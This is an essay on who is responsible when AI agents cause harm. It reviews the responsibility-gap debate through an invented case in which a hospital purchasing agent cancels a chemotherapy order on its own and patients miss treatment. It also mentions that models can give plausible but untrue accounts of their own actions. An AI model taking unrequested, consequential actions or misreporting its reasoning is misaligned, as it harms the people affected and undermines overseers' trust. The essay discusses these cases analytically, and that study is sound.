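# Who Is Responsible for What AI Agents Do: Engineers, Companies and the Responsibility Gap

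## Agents, the people behind them, and what responsibility means

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its actions and using tools with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses, answer customers and buy supplies. When an agent does harm, the person who gave it the task may have been asleep, and the engineers who built it may never have heard of the people it affected. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone is then properly responsible. They call a case where no one is responsible a *responsibility gap*, a phrase the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. Whether such gaps exist depends partly on how agents work and who makes which decisions when building and running them. It also depends on what "responsible" means, since the word has several meanings.

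### How an agent comes to do what it does

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. Because those steps change things in other systems, an agent's errors spread into records, workflows and later decisions, according to *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026).

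Being agentic is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. An agent qualified if it could do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, write to a computer as well as read from it, and handle vague requests. They use words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention.

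An engineer writes the steps of an ordinary program in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a language model determines an agent's actions, their order and their number while the system is running. A run may take a handful of steps or thousands. The output of an early step becomes part of the input to later ones, so an early misreading can affect everything after it.

Training gives the model tendencies. Anthropic, for example, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. The company reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. The engineers' work changes how often the model pauses, but no one can tell from that rate whether it will pause over a particular order.

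In Anthropic's account, what an agent does depends on three components besides the model: the harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. A harness might require confirmation before the agent submits any expense claim, whatever the model tends to do. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software that turns a model's output into actions, and collects evidence of how much it matters. In one early demonstration, putting GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. A newer benchmark, WildClawBench, keeps the task and workspace constant and varies only the harness, and the results still differ. The model alone therefore rarely explains a harm fully, and a firm that had no part in training the model may have determined whether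 the harm could happen.

### A hospital, a purchasing agent and a cancelled order

In an invented case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a purchasing agent. An engineer at the firm writes the agent's instructions, including one to cancel duplicate orders, and connects the agent to suppliers' ordering systems. A hospital buys the agent and links it to its pharmacy records. The pharmacy's purchasing manager gives the agent a standing task to keep drugs in stock and avoid paying twice.

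One night the agent finds two orders for the same quantity of the same chemotherapy drug, dated one day apart. The first is to restock the shelf, and the second is for a group of new patients. The agent mistakes the second for a duplicate and cancels it. Nobody notices until the shelf is empty, and several patients miss treatment.

| Party | In the hospital case | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
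| Engineer | The individuals who train the model at the laboratory or build the agent at the firm | Training methods, the wording of instructions, which actions wait for approval, all within limits their employer sets |
| Developer | The laboratory (for the model) and the software firm (for the agent) | What to test, when to release, what to tell buyers |
| Deployer | The hospital | Whether to let an agent order drugs at all, which records it can reach, who watches it |
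| User | The purchasing manager | The goal, and how to phrase it |
| Person harmed | The patients | Nothing |

Authors use different labels. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and the hospital would be a deployer under the Act too. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm in the middle the "deployer" and the hospital the "user".

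Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that builds an agent usually uses another company's model. After a business set them up, six of the agents could start on a trigger, such as a new email or a database change, and run in the background with no human involved during the task.

Reed and colleagues distinguish autonomy over the goal, which only the human user has, from autonomy over the solution, which the agent has. In this case, the purchasing manager wanted drugs in stock and no double payments, but never asked the agent to cancel that order. Information is also divided. Developers know the model's limits and typical failures but not how buyers will use it. The hospital knows what a missing chemotherapy drug means but may not know that the model sometimes merges similar records. The firm customises the agent for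 the setting where the harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the laboratory has.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

When the patients ask who is responsible, they could be asking at least five questions.

They may want to know what *caused* the missed treatment. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The laboratory's training, the firm's instruction about duplicates, the hospital's decision to let the agent run unattended and the cancellation itself can all pass this test. On their account, causing a harm is necessary but far from sufficient for either moral responsibility or legal liability.

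They may want to know who is *blameworthy*, meaning who deserves blame because of their own fault. Suppose the engineer at the firm had seen the agent merge separate orders in testing and kept quiet to protect the release date. Then the engineer caused the harm and also fell short of a standard of care that everyone is entitled to expect. If the engineer had written the same instruction without seeing the problem in testing, they may have done nothing wrong.

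*Answerability* requires less. The head of the pharmacy owes the patients an explanation and a justification of what happened under her management whether or not she is at fault, and an honest account may show that she is not.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it. It often follows blame, but the law can impose it without blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer wasn't careless, and strict liability can require payment even from someone who took reasonable care.

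All four of these concern something that has already gone wrong. A *forward-looking duty* exists beforehand, as a lawyer's responsibilities to a client do from the first meeting. The hospital has a duty to keep cancer drugs available, and the firm has one to test its agent. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty must be clear, fit its context, be achievable, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to review every overnight cancellation would not be achievable for the purchasing manager, who also works the day shift. An engineer who is ordered to ship on time, and so can't make the product acceptably safe, has conflicting duties before any patient is harmed.

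In this scheme, the agent itself can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues follow the prevailing view that it cannot be morally or legally responsible. Their reason is that it cannot choose not to act as it does.

### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually recognise two conditions for a person to be open to praise or blame for an action, each necessary and together sufficient.

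The *control condition* requires that the person had enough influence over the outcome. Suppose a crowded train brakes and throws a passenger onto a stranger's bag, breaking the laptop inside. She caused the damage and may even have seen it coming, but she could not have stopped it, so the stranger would be wrong to blame her.

The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, what their act could lead to. A host who serves a cake with ground almonds to a guest who never mentioned their nut allergy has an excuse, even though the host controlled everything about the cake. If the guest had written "nut allergy" on the reply card and the host had not bothered to read it, the excuse would fail, because the host should have known.

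In the hospital, knowledge and control tend to lie with different people. The laboratory's engineers could have trained the model to ask more often, but they had no way to foresee this pharmacy. The purchasing manager, who could see what a shortage would do to patients, had no part in deciding how the agent recognises duplicates. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that coherent accountability needs knowledge and the ability to control in the same place at the same time. Whether anyone in the chain has both depends on what each party had tested, what they had read, and what they could have changed.

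### What counts as a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible, though nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. If a storm closes the road and the drug arrives late despite every reasonable precaution, there is no responsibility gap, because it doesn't seem that anyone should be held responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) excludes natural disasters for this reason.

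Da Silva also allows for a gap when someone is partly responsible, not only when nobody is. He defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can assign to people and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Suppose the purchasing manager skimmed past the cancellation in a long overnight summary. She is slightly at fault, but that seems too little responsibility for missed chemotherapy, so a gap can remain.

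He also discusses Johannes Himmelreich's conditions for a responsibility gap, which fit AI agents closely. A gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been responsible. A human clerk who cancelled a chemotherapy order without checking would plainly be responsible, so whether the hospital case is a gap depends on whether anyone is responsible for the cancellation. The definition is still disputed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

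### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the single phrase hides four problems with different causes.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, which gives people new and legitimate excuses. In the hospital case, the gap arises if the laboratory, the firm and the hospital each took reasonable care and none of them could have foreseen the cancellation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful, and that victims may go without compensation or turn on a scapegoat. They think large bureaucracies produced this gap before AI did, through the problem of many hands, where many people each contribute a little to an outcome.

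The *moral accountability gap* concerns people's ability to explain their conduct to one another. If a patient asks why the drug never came, the head of pharmacy can say that the agent cancelled the order, but she may not be able to say why it treated two orders as one. Asking the agent may not help, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the truth, as Reed and colleagues point out. Engineers can have the same difficulty with each other when none of them can say what the whole system is for or how their part serves it.

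If the hospital is public, there may also be a *public accountability gap*. Public bodies must explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a health board. The board summons the hospital's director, who refers it to the software firm, which calls the agent's design a trade secret. Private engineers now make choices that a purchasing officer used to make, and the board cannot easily inspect their work. A private hospital would also owe its patients an explanation, but it would not have to answer to a public forum in this way.

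The *active responsibility gap* arises when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. It can exist even when nothing goes wrong. The laboratory's engineers may think of drug supply as the firm's concern, while the firm leaves clinical risk to the hospital and the hospital assumes that somebody has tested for it. An engineer may also see the danger but have neither the training to fix it nor the authority to delay the release.

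### Closing one gap and leaving another

If the hospital's insurer paid every patient in full within a month, the patients would still not know whether anyone had been careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, against those who hope new liability rules will settle the matter, that finding out who pays does not tell you who is responsible or how to prevent the next case. A rich company may simply absorb the cost. Liability also does not cover risky conduct that does no provable harm, which here would include every earlier night when the agent cancelled a genuine order and a pharmacist happened to reorder in time.

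A good explanation can still leave open who, if anyone, is to blame. Suppose the firm produces a complete record showing how the agent matched the two orders, that the firm had tested it on thousands of similar pairs without an error, and that the hospital had followed the instructions. The patients now understand what happened, including that there may be nobody to blame. Da Silva argues that requiring explainable AI could improve public accountability while leaving a culpability gap unchanged. He therefore objects to grouping the four problems under one name. He is right that a remedy for one should not be treated as a remedy for all, and the term "responsibility gap" on its own is clearest when it refers to the backward-looking mismatch.

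The four are nevertheless connected in practice, especially because forward-looking responsibility can affect who is at fault later. If the hospital had appointed a pharmacist to approve every change to a cancer-drug order, taught her how the agent fails and given her time to check, she would have had both control and knowledge. A careless approval would then have been her fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reason the same way about a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider the argument more controversial for the technology's developers, who have less power over its release.

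## The argument that nobody is responsible

In the hospital case someone may well have been careless, such as an engineer who saw the agent merge orders in testing and kept quiet. But Andreas Matthias claims that for some harms done by learning machines, even a full investigation would find nobody to blame. Most later contributions to the debate defend or attack one step of his argument.

### Matthias's argument

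In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, which transfers control from the maker to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle that works normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. But no manual can list everything that a learning machine will do.

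His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some behaviour of learning machines is beyond the control and knowledge of both makers and operators.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Justice nevertheless calls for someone to be responsible.
5. So some harms fall into a responsibility gap.

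Matthias assumes that the machine isn't responsible, an assumption other philosophers dispute. He spends most of the paper on the loss of control, which he thinks happened in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every statement, so every error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch. Some systems keep learning by trial and error after installation. They have to make mistakes to improve, so their makers must permit errors that an ordinary programmer would remove. If the system also acts out of its maker's sight, the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

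One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. Its designers made false alarms more likely to avoid missing real cancers. Matthias thinks someone must answer for a false alarm, but the programmer did the best he could. Having an expert check every result would defeat the program's purpose, since it is for places with no expert.

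A third example from Matthias causes trouble for his argument. A NASA technician steers a Mars rover by remote control through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. But when a rover that steers itself falls into a hole, he sees a responsibility gap. Nobody had enough control in either case, so lack of control alone can't explain the difference. Matthias needs a reason why justice requires a responsible person when the machine made the decision but not when the weather did the damage.

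### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives such a reason in the case of war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has full information and hasn't malfunctioned. It kills them because, say, guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Otherwise the army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives can't learn who decided to kill and why. He considers three candidates for this responsibility.

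The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever deploys it despite the warning. More importantly, a weapon that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

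One could hold the commanding officer responsible for sending the weapon despite knowing that it might go wrong, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. Sparrow grants that this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they select targets themselves. If the machine really chooses, the officer's order did not determine who died, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine's autonomy grows.

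That leaves the machine, which Sparrow argues nobody can hold responsible unless they can punish it. Punishment, he says, requires real suffering, of a kind that would make people feel remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. No existing or planned weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be responsible. He concludes that deploying such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

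The argument depends heavily on the difference between a machine that is unpredictable and one that really chooses. Sparrow admits that this difference remains somewhat mysterious, and he treats the weapons of 2007 as still comparable to artillery. The purchasing agent selects its own steps, but that alone doesn't show that it really chooses. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that describing functional independence as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

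Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, gives Sparrow a different answer, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons. This answer does not fit the hospital case well. The hospital, the software firm and the laboratory are separate organisations joined by contracts, so none of them can give orders to the others as a general can to subordinates.

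### Control over what?

Matthias and Sparrow both hold that responsibility requires control over the particular act. In ordinary life, people often blame someone who had less control than that. Someone who leaves the gate open for an aggressive dog doesn't control whom it bites, but is still to blame for the bite. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) uses a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect, and argues that weak control is enough. By that standard, the engineer who wrote the instruction about duplicates, and who could have made cancellations wait for approval, had control over the missed chemotherapy.

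Himmelreich (2019) makes a similar reply to the argument about weapons. He argues that commanders do control *whether* autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he aims to show more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A commander who can't decide which people a weapon will attack can still decide not to deploy it. Likewise, the hospital can't control which orders the agent will cancel, but it can remove the agent's permission to cancel any.

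Besides switching permissions on or off, engineers can shape an agent's attitude to risk, meaning how far it will accept a chance of a bad outcome for a chance of a better one. An agent built to avoid the worst outcome would leave two drug orders in place when it was unsure whether one was a duplicate, and the hospital would sometimes pay twice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set or limit that attitude. The purchasing manager would have some control over the risks a proxy takes, but much less over those an off-the-shelf tool takes.

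Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases human responsibility on the fact that a machine does nothing until somebody starts it. He imagines a fully automated car factory where a person presses a button to start each production cycle. In a normal cycle, the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the product. In another cycle, a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around a makeshift component. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible if that car hurts someone, since the person could neither foresee nor control the redesign. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they executed a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning and, unlike a living thing, could not refuse the input.

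This shows that a person began the process, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Who began it is also unclear when an agent starts on a trigger. If a supplier's email sets off the run that cancels the order, the supplier may not know that the agent exists. Whoever set up the trigger is more relevant, and their responsibility depends on what they knew and what precautions they took.

Setting an agent's training, tools and permissions therefore does seem to be enough for control, as long as a different setting would have made the harm less likely. But this is a weak kind of control, and many parties have it. Even the hospital's electricity supplier could have stopped the cancellation by cutting the power. If control is this common, who is to blame must depend mostly on knowledge and fault.

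### Knowing the kind of harm but not the case

An engineer might know that the agent sometimes mistakes similar orders for duplicates, even though no engineer could know that it would cancel this order on this night. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote. He writes that if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it doesn't help with the question of responsibility.

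Some arithmetic shows why the footnote is too quick. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels one order in every 10,000 it checks, and 200 hospitals each run 50 checks a night. That makes 10,000 checks and, on average, one wrongful cancellation every night. The chance that any particular check goes wrong is 0.01%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^70,000 ≈ 99.9%.

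The engineer can't say which hospital will be affected but can be almost certain that one will be. A driver who speeds past a school every morning is in the same position, and nobody would excuse him on the grounds that he didn't know which child he would hit.

The kind of harm can't be too general, though. Everyone knows that software sometimes fails, and knowing it doesn't help anyone prevent a particular failure. But an engineer who knows that an agent sometimes treats two orders for the same drug and quantity as one can add a check. A reasonable test is whether the person knew, or should have known, enough to identify a precaution. Failures that no reasonable testing would have revealed don't meet it. Matthias is right that makers lack the necessary knowledge of some failures, but those failures are far fewer than the acts that nobody could have predicted individually.

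### Tracing the fault to the release

A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he could have foreseen the danger. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier faulty choice. Khomkhunsorn contrasts the drunk driver with someone who has no earlier fault to trace back to, because a stranger spiked his drink.

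Applied to AI, the reply is that the fault lies in releasing a system known to be unpredictable. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle that she can't control or predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs argues that she is clearly to blame and that the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. Matthias had already allowed, in another footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for anyone who relies on tracing.

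Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. He argues that even a company with the best intentions would have no say in the machine's behaviour after release. He compares such a machine to a cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with cowboys who can pick their own direction, and asks whether anyone would issue it to the police. The example seems to help his opponents, because if a cowboy killed a bystander, the obvious person to blame would be whoever had issued the gun. His argument also covers only autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, and he says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. The makers of present agents can influence what they do, since changing the harness changes what the same model does.

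Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice does not work when that choice was not faulty. Suppose the software firm tested the agent on thousands of realistic orders, warned the hospital about what it found, and had good evidence that the agent made fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. The firm was right to release the agent, even though it knew the agent would sometimes fail. A surgeon who performs a thousand justified operations, each with a small risk of death, can likewise expect to lose a patient without having wronged any of them. Miller argues that even with weapons that learn, unpredictability does not necessarily make their use unacceptable under restricted conditions.

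The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised a more general doubt in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005). Tracing works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen the later outcome when they made the earlier choice. Vargas describes Jeff, who as a teenager sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. He becomes one, and years later, as a manager, he lays off employees callously. Jeff seems blameworthy for how he treats them, but at fifteen he couldn't reasonably have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that many judgments of responsibility can't rest on tracing, even when people assume they do.

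John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs, only that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. The same question arises about how specific an engineer's knowledge must be, and the answer varies along the supply chain. An engineer at the software firm knew that the agent would order medicines, so a missing medicine was a foreseeable kind of harm. An engineer at the laboratory may have adjusted the model's training a year earlier to make it finish more tasks. She could foresee that some users would suffer from an overeager agent, but that was too vague for her to know what to change. The tracing argument is therefore strong against the firm if it skipped its tests, but weak against her.

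### Two careful engineers

Suppose two engineers, Mara and Tom, build the same purchasing agent at different firms, with the same instructions, tests and warnings. Both do everything a careful engineer should. Mara's agent goes to a hospital that never places two similar orders in one week. Tom's goes to the hospital in the example, and patients miss their chemotherapy.

If blame depends on what people did and could have known, neither Mara nor Tom deserves any. But many people would feel that Tom bears some responsibility, and Tom might agree. This is an example of *moral luck*, in which people judge someone partly by things outside that person's control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in 1976. Some philosophers conclude that such judgments are mistakes, while others think that outcomes do affect what a person is responsible for.

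Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called *agent-regret*, and others would think less of him if he felt nothing. Tom can reasonably feel it too, and it may lead him to explain the design to the patients and help to fix it. But it doesn't follow that the patients would be right to blame him. His conduct was no different from Mara's, so if they blame only Tom, they are reacting to the harm.

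That weakens one reason to accept the gap argument. People may feel strongly that somebody must be responsible for the missed treatment because the outcome was so bad, and the feeling would then be poor evidence of a responsibility gap.

Luck can also hide fault. If Mara and Tom had both skipped their tests, they would have been equally careless, but only Tom would have faced an inquiry. Anyone who wants to judge engineers by their conduct also has to look at the releases that happened to do no harm.

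### Must someone be responsible?

Königs thinks that responsibility gaps may exist but that nobody has said clearly when. He defines a gap as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. Autonomy doesn't excuse negligence, recklessness or malice, so a gap can arise only when everyone has acted with due care. Königs asks for an example of careful conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

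Königs then asks what would be bad about a gap. One common worry, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share, is that people with an excuse will be less careful. Königs replies that careless people can still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment, because a gap excuses only people who took care. His reply is sound as long as others can tell who took care. When nobody can explain why an agent cancelled an order, a firm that skipped its tests can pass itself off as unlucky. Someone was at fault, but the lack of evidence weakens the incentive to take care.

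Sparrow gives another answer, that killing people when nobody is responsible disrespects them. Königs points out that a weapon can spare civilians and use no more force than necessary whether or not anyone is responsible for its actions. He also argues that states can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments, and that saving a single life matters more than sending a respectful message. His reply is convincing about symbolic respect, but less convincing as an answer to relatives who want to know why someone died. They need a person who will explain the decision, and that person doesn't have to be guilty of anything.

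Champagne thinks it makes no sense to ask what is bad about a responsibility gap. He compares a gap to a calamity, which by definition troubles somebody, whereas a hurricane at sea may trouble nobody. Because assigning responsibility does good, he argues, being unable to assign it is bad by definition. Königs had anticipated this kind of definition and attributes one to Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who count a case as a gap only if it is appropriate to hold someone responsible and nobody can justly bear the responsibility. If that is what the term means, Königs says, his claim is that there are no gaps. He and Champagne are therefore partly arguing about what "gap" means. The substantive question is whether it can be appropriate to demand a culprit when everyone was careful.

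Köhler, Roughley and Sauer deny that AI creates such cases. As Khomkhunsorn summarizes their view, AI has not fundamentally changed how morality and law assign responsibility. The argument is that if someone was careless, that person is to blame, and if nobody was, the harm was an accident and looking for a culprit is a mistake. Khomkhunsorn makes the second point with the idea of *blameless harm*. An attentive driver who is within the speed limit hits and kills a pedestrian who darts into the road. The death is terrible, but nobody is to blame for it, because the driver didn't intend the harm, was neither negligent nor reckless, and could not have prevented it.

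Khomkhunsorn therefore rejects the culpability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished, but accepts their gaps in accountability and active responsibility. People who rely heavily on automation can stop seeing its results as their own. They then fail to explain what happened and lose sight of what others may expect of them. That seems right about the pharmacy, where the staff might come to think of cancelled orders as the agent's business. His case against the culpability gap is weaker. He sets aside the knowledge condition by arguing that the dangers of systems such as autonomous cars and weapons are foreseeable, but a purchasing agent looks like office software, and its danger to patients is easier to miss.

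*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) opposes both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, on the grounds that no technology-based gap exists. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, but it can also adapt badly. A hospital that always blamed the purchasing manager would never lack someone to hold responsible, but it would often treat her unjustly. Tigard's view needs a standard for telling fair adaptations from convenient ones, and the obvious candidates are control and knowledge.

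The argument from carelessness or accident also assumes that fault is either present or absent. In practice, the laboratory's warning may have been a little vague, the firm's tests a little limited and the manager's reading a little hasty, which leaves a partial gap of the kind Da Silva allows for. This gap has little to do with the machine's autonomy. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the gap attributed to AI reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions about collective agency. Königs leaves the problem of many hands out of his discussion, so his optimism does not settle cases like this one.

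### When the makers publish the failures

Unlike Matthias's lift, most agents built on language models don't change their own settings while they work. Their developers fix the model's weights before release, and afterwards only its inputs vary, such as instructions, records, tool results and notes from earlier tasks. Developers can therefore test the same model that customers will use, but they can't test every situation it will be used in, and they still can't predict its future behaviour from its weights.

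Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers also publish much of what they find in system cards, which describe how a model performed in tests and how it failed. If the laboratory reports in its card that the model sometimes confuses similar records during long tasks, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about this kind of failure. It has also avoided the fault Matthias mentions in his footnote, which is selling a risky machine without a warning. On Sparrow's account, responsibility for an acknowledged limitation passes to those who deploy the system anyway.

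Whether responsibility really passes to the recipient of a warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. The software firm knows that its agent will compare drug orders, and it can make every cancellation wait for approval. Once it has the card, it has both knowledge and control. If it doesn't bother to read the card, it is like the host who ignored the note about a nut allergy. The hospital may receive only a long document about a general-purpose model, with no mention of medicines, and so learn very little about its own risk despite having formally been warned.

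A warning also doesn't excuse a failure that the laboratory could easily have fixed. A car maker that knows its brakes sometimes fail can't meet its duty just by saying so in the manual. The laboratory has to show that it took reasonable steps to reduce the failure before it passed the remaining risk to others, and that the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

The strongest remaining case for a responsibility gap is a failure that no card lists and no reasonable test would have found. The first hospital where it happens may have nobody to blame. Once someone reports the failure, other developers and deployers can look for it, so the same harm at a second hospital is much harder to excuse.

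## How engineers come to stand apart from the consequences

Whether engineers at other firms act on the first hospital's report depends partly on whether they think of hospital patients as their concern. An engineer may work on one small part of the system, years before the harm and a continent away from it. Other people decide how to use that work, and someone else bears the consequences if it goes wrong. Some of this distance takes away knowledge or control, and so can lessen the engineer's responsibility, while some of it only makes the engineer feel less responsible.

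### Time and place

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The delay doesn't excuse the person who left the glass, and distance wouldn't either. The same goes for an engineer who finished her part of the purchasing agent two years ago, five thousand miles from the hospital.

Time and place affect how much the engineer can know. A nurse sees at once that the drug hasn't come, but the engineer may never hear about it, and hospitals may have changed their record systems since she ran her tests. Not knowing excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have found out. When an agent runs on its maker's servers, the firm can collect records of what the agent does and change it after release, which the maker of a candle can't do. If the firm never asked hospitals about wrong cancellations, it chose not to find out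 about them.

Engineers also feel more responsible when they are close to the people affected. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study, the one respondent who worked on healthcare AI took a more personal view of responsibility than the others and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Yet even the respondents committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility with users.

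### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming the official at the top, who may have known nothing about it, and blaming the whole group, which lets each member avoid personal responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. On this approach, a clerk who signs an unlawful order is not excused because another clerk would have signed it.

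Each person's blame doesn't have to shrink as more people are involved. If three people push a parked car into a river, each is to blame for the loss of the whole car, not a third of it. Likewise, an engineer who hides a defect is no less to blame when forty colleagues worked on the product, even if they all knew about the defect and are also to blame.

But dividing the work can leave people without the knowledge they need. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers built in. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also arise from how several suppliers' parts work together, and so appear only in use. Suppose the model compares drug names and quantities correctly, the instruction to cancel duplicates is sensible, and the hospital's records are accurate,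 but the agent never reads the field that shows which patients an order is for. Each part would pass its own test, but the agent would still cancel the chemotherapy as a duplicate.

In that case, it matters whether anyone was assigned to test the parts together. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking problem of many hands, where something went wrong and nobody knows who was responsible, from a forward-looking one, where people need to act together to get something done. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson's remedy was to create extra bodies with a duty of oversight and to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. At the software firm, the manager who divides the work has to assign someone to test the whole. If she forgets, she is at fault, even if every engineer under her did their part well.

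In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability:

- *Many hands.* Teams and companies build software together, so no single person seems to be its author.
- *Bugs.* Everyone expects software to contain errors, so people treat the harm they cause as bad luck.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the computer and stop looking for the human decision behind what it did.
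- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim the rights of an owner over their software, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, weak testing and a missing hardware safeguard all contributed.

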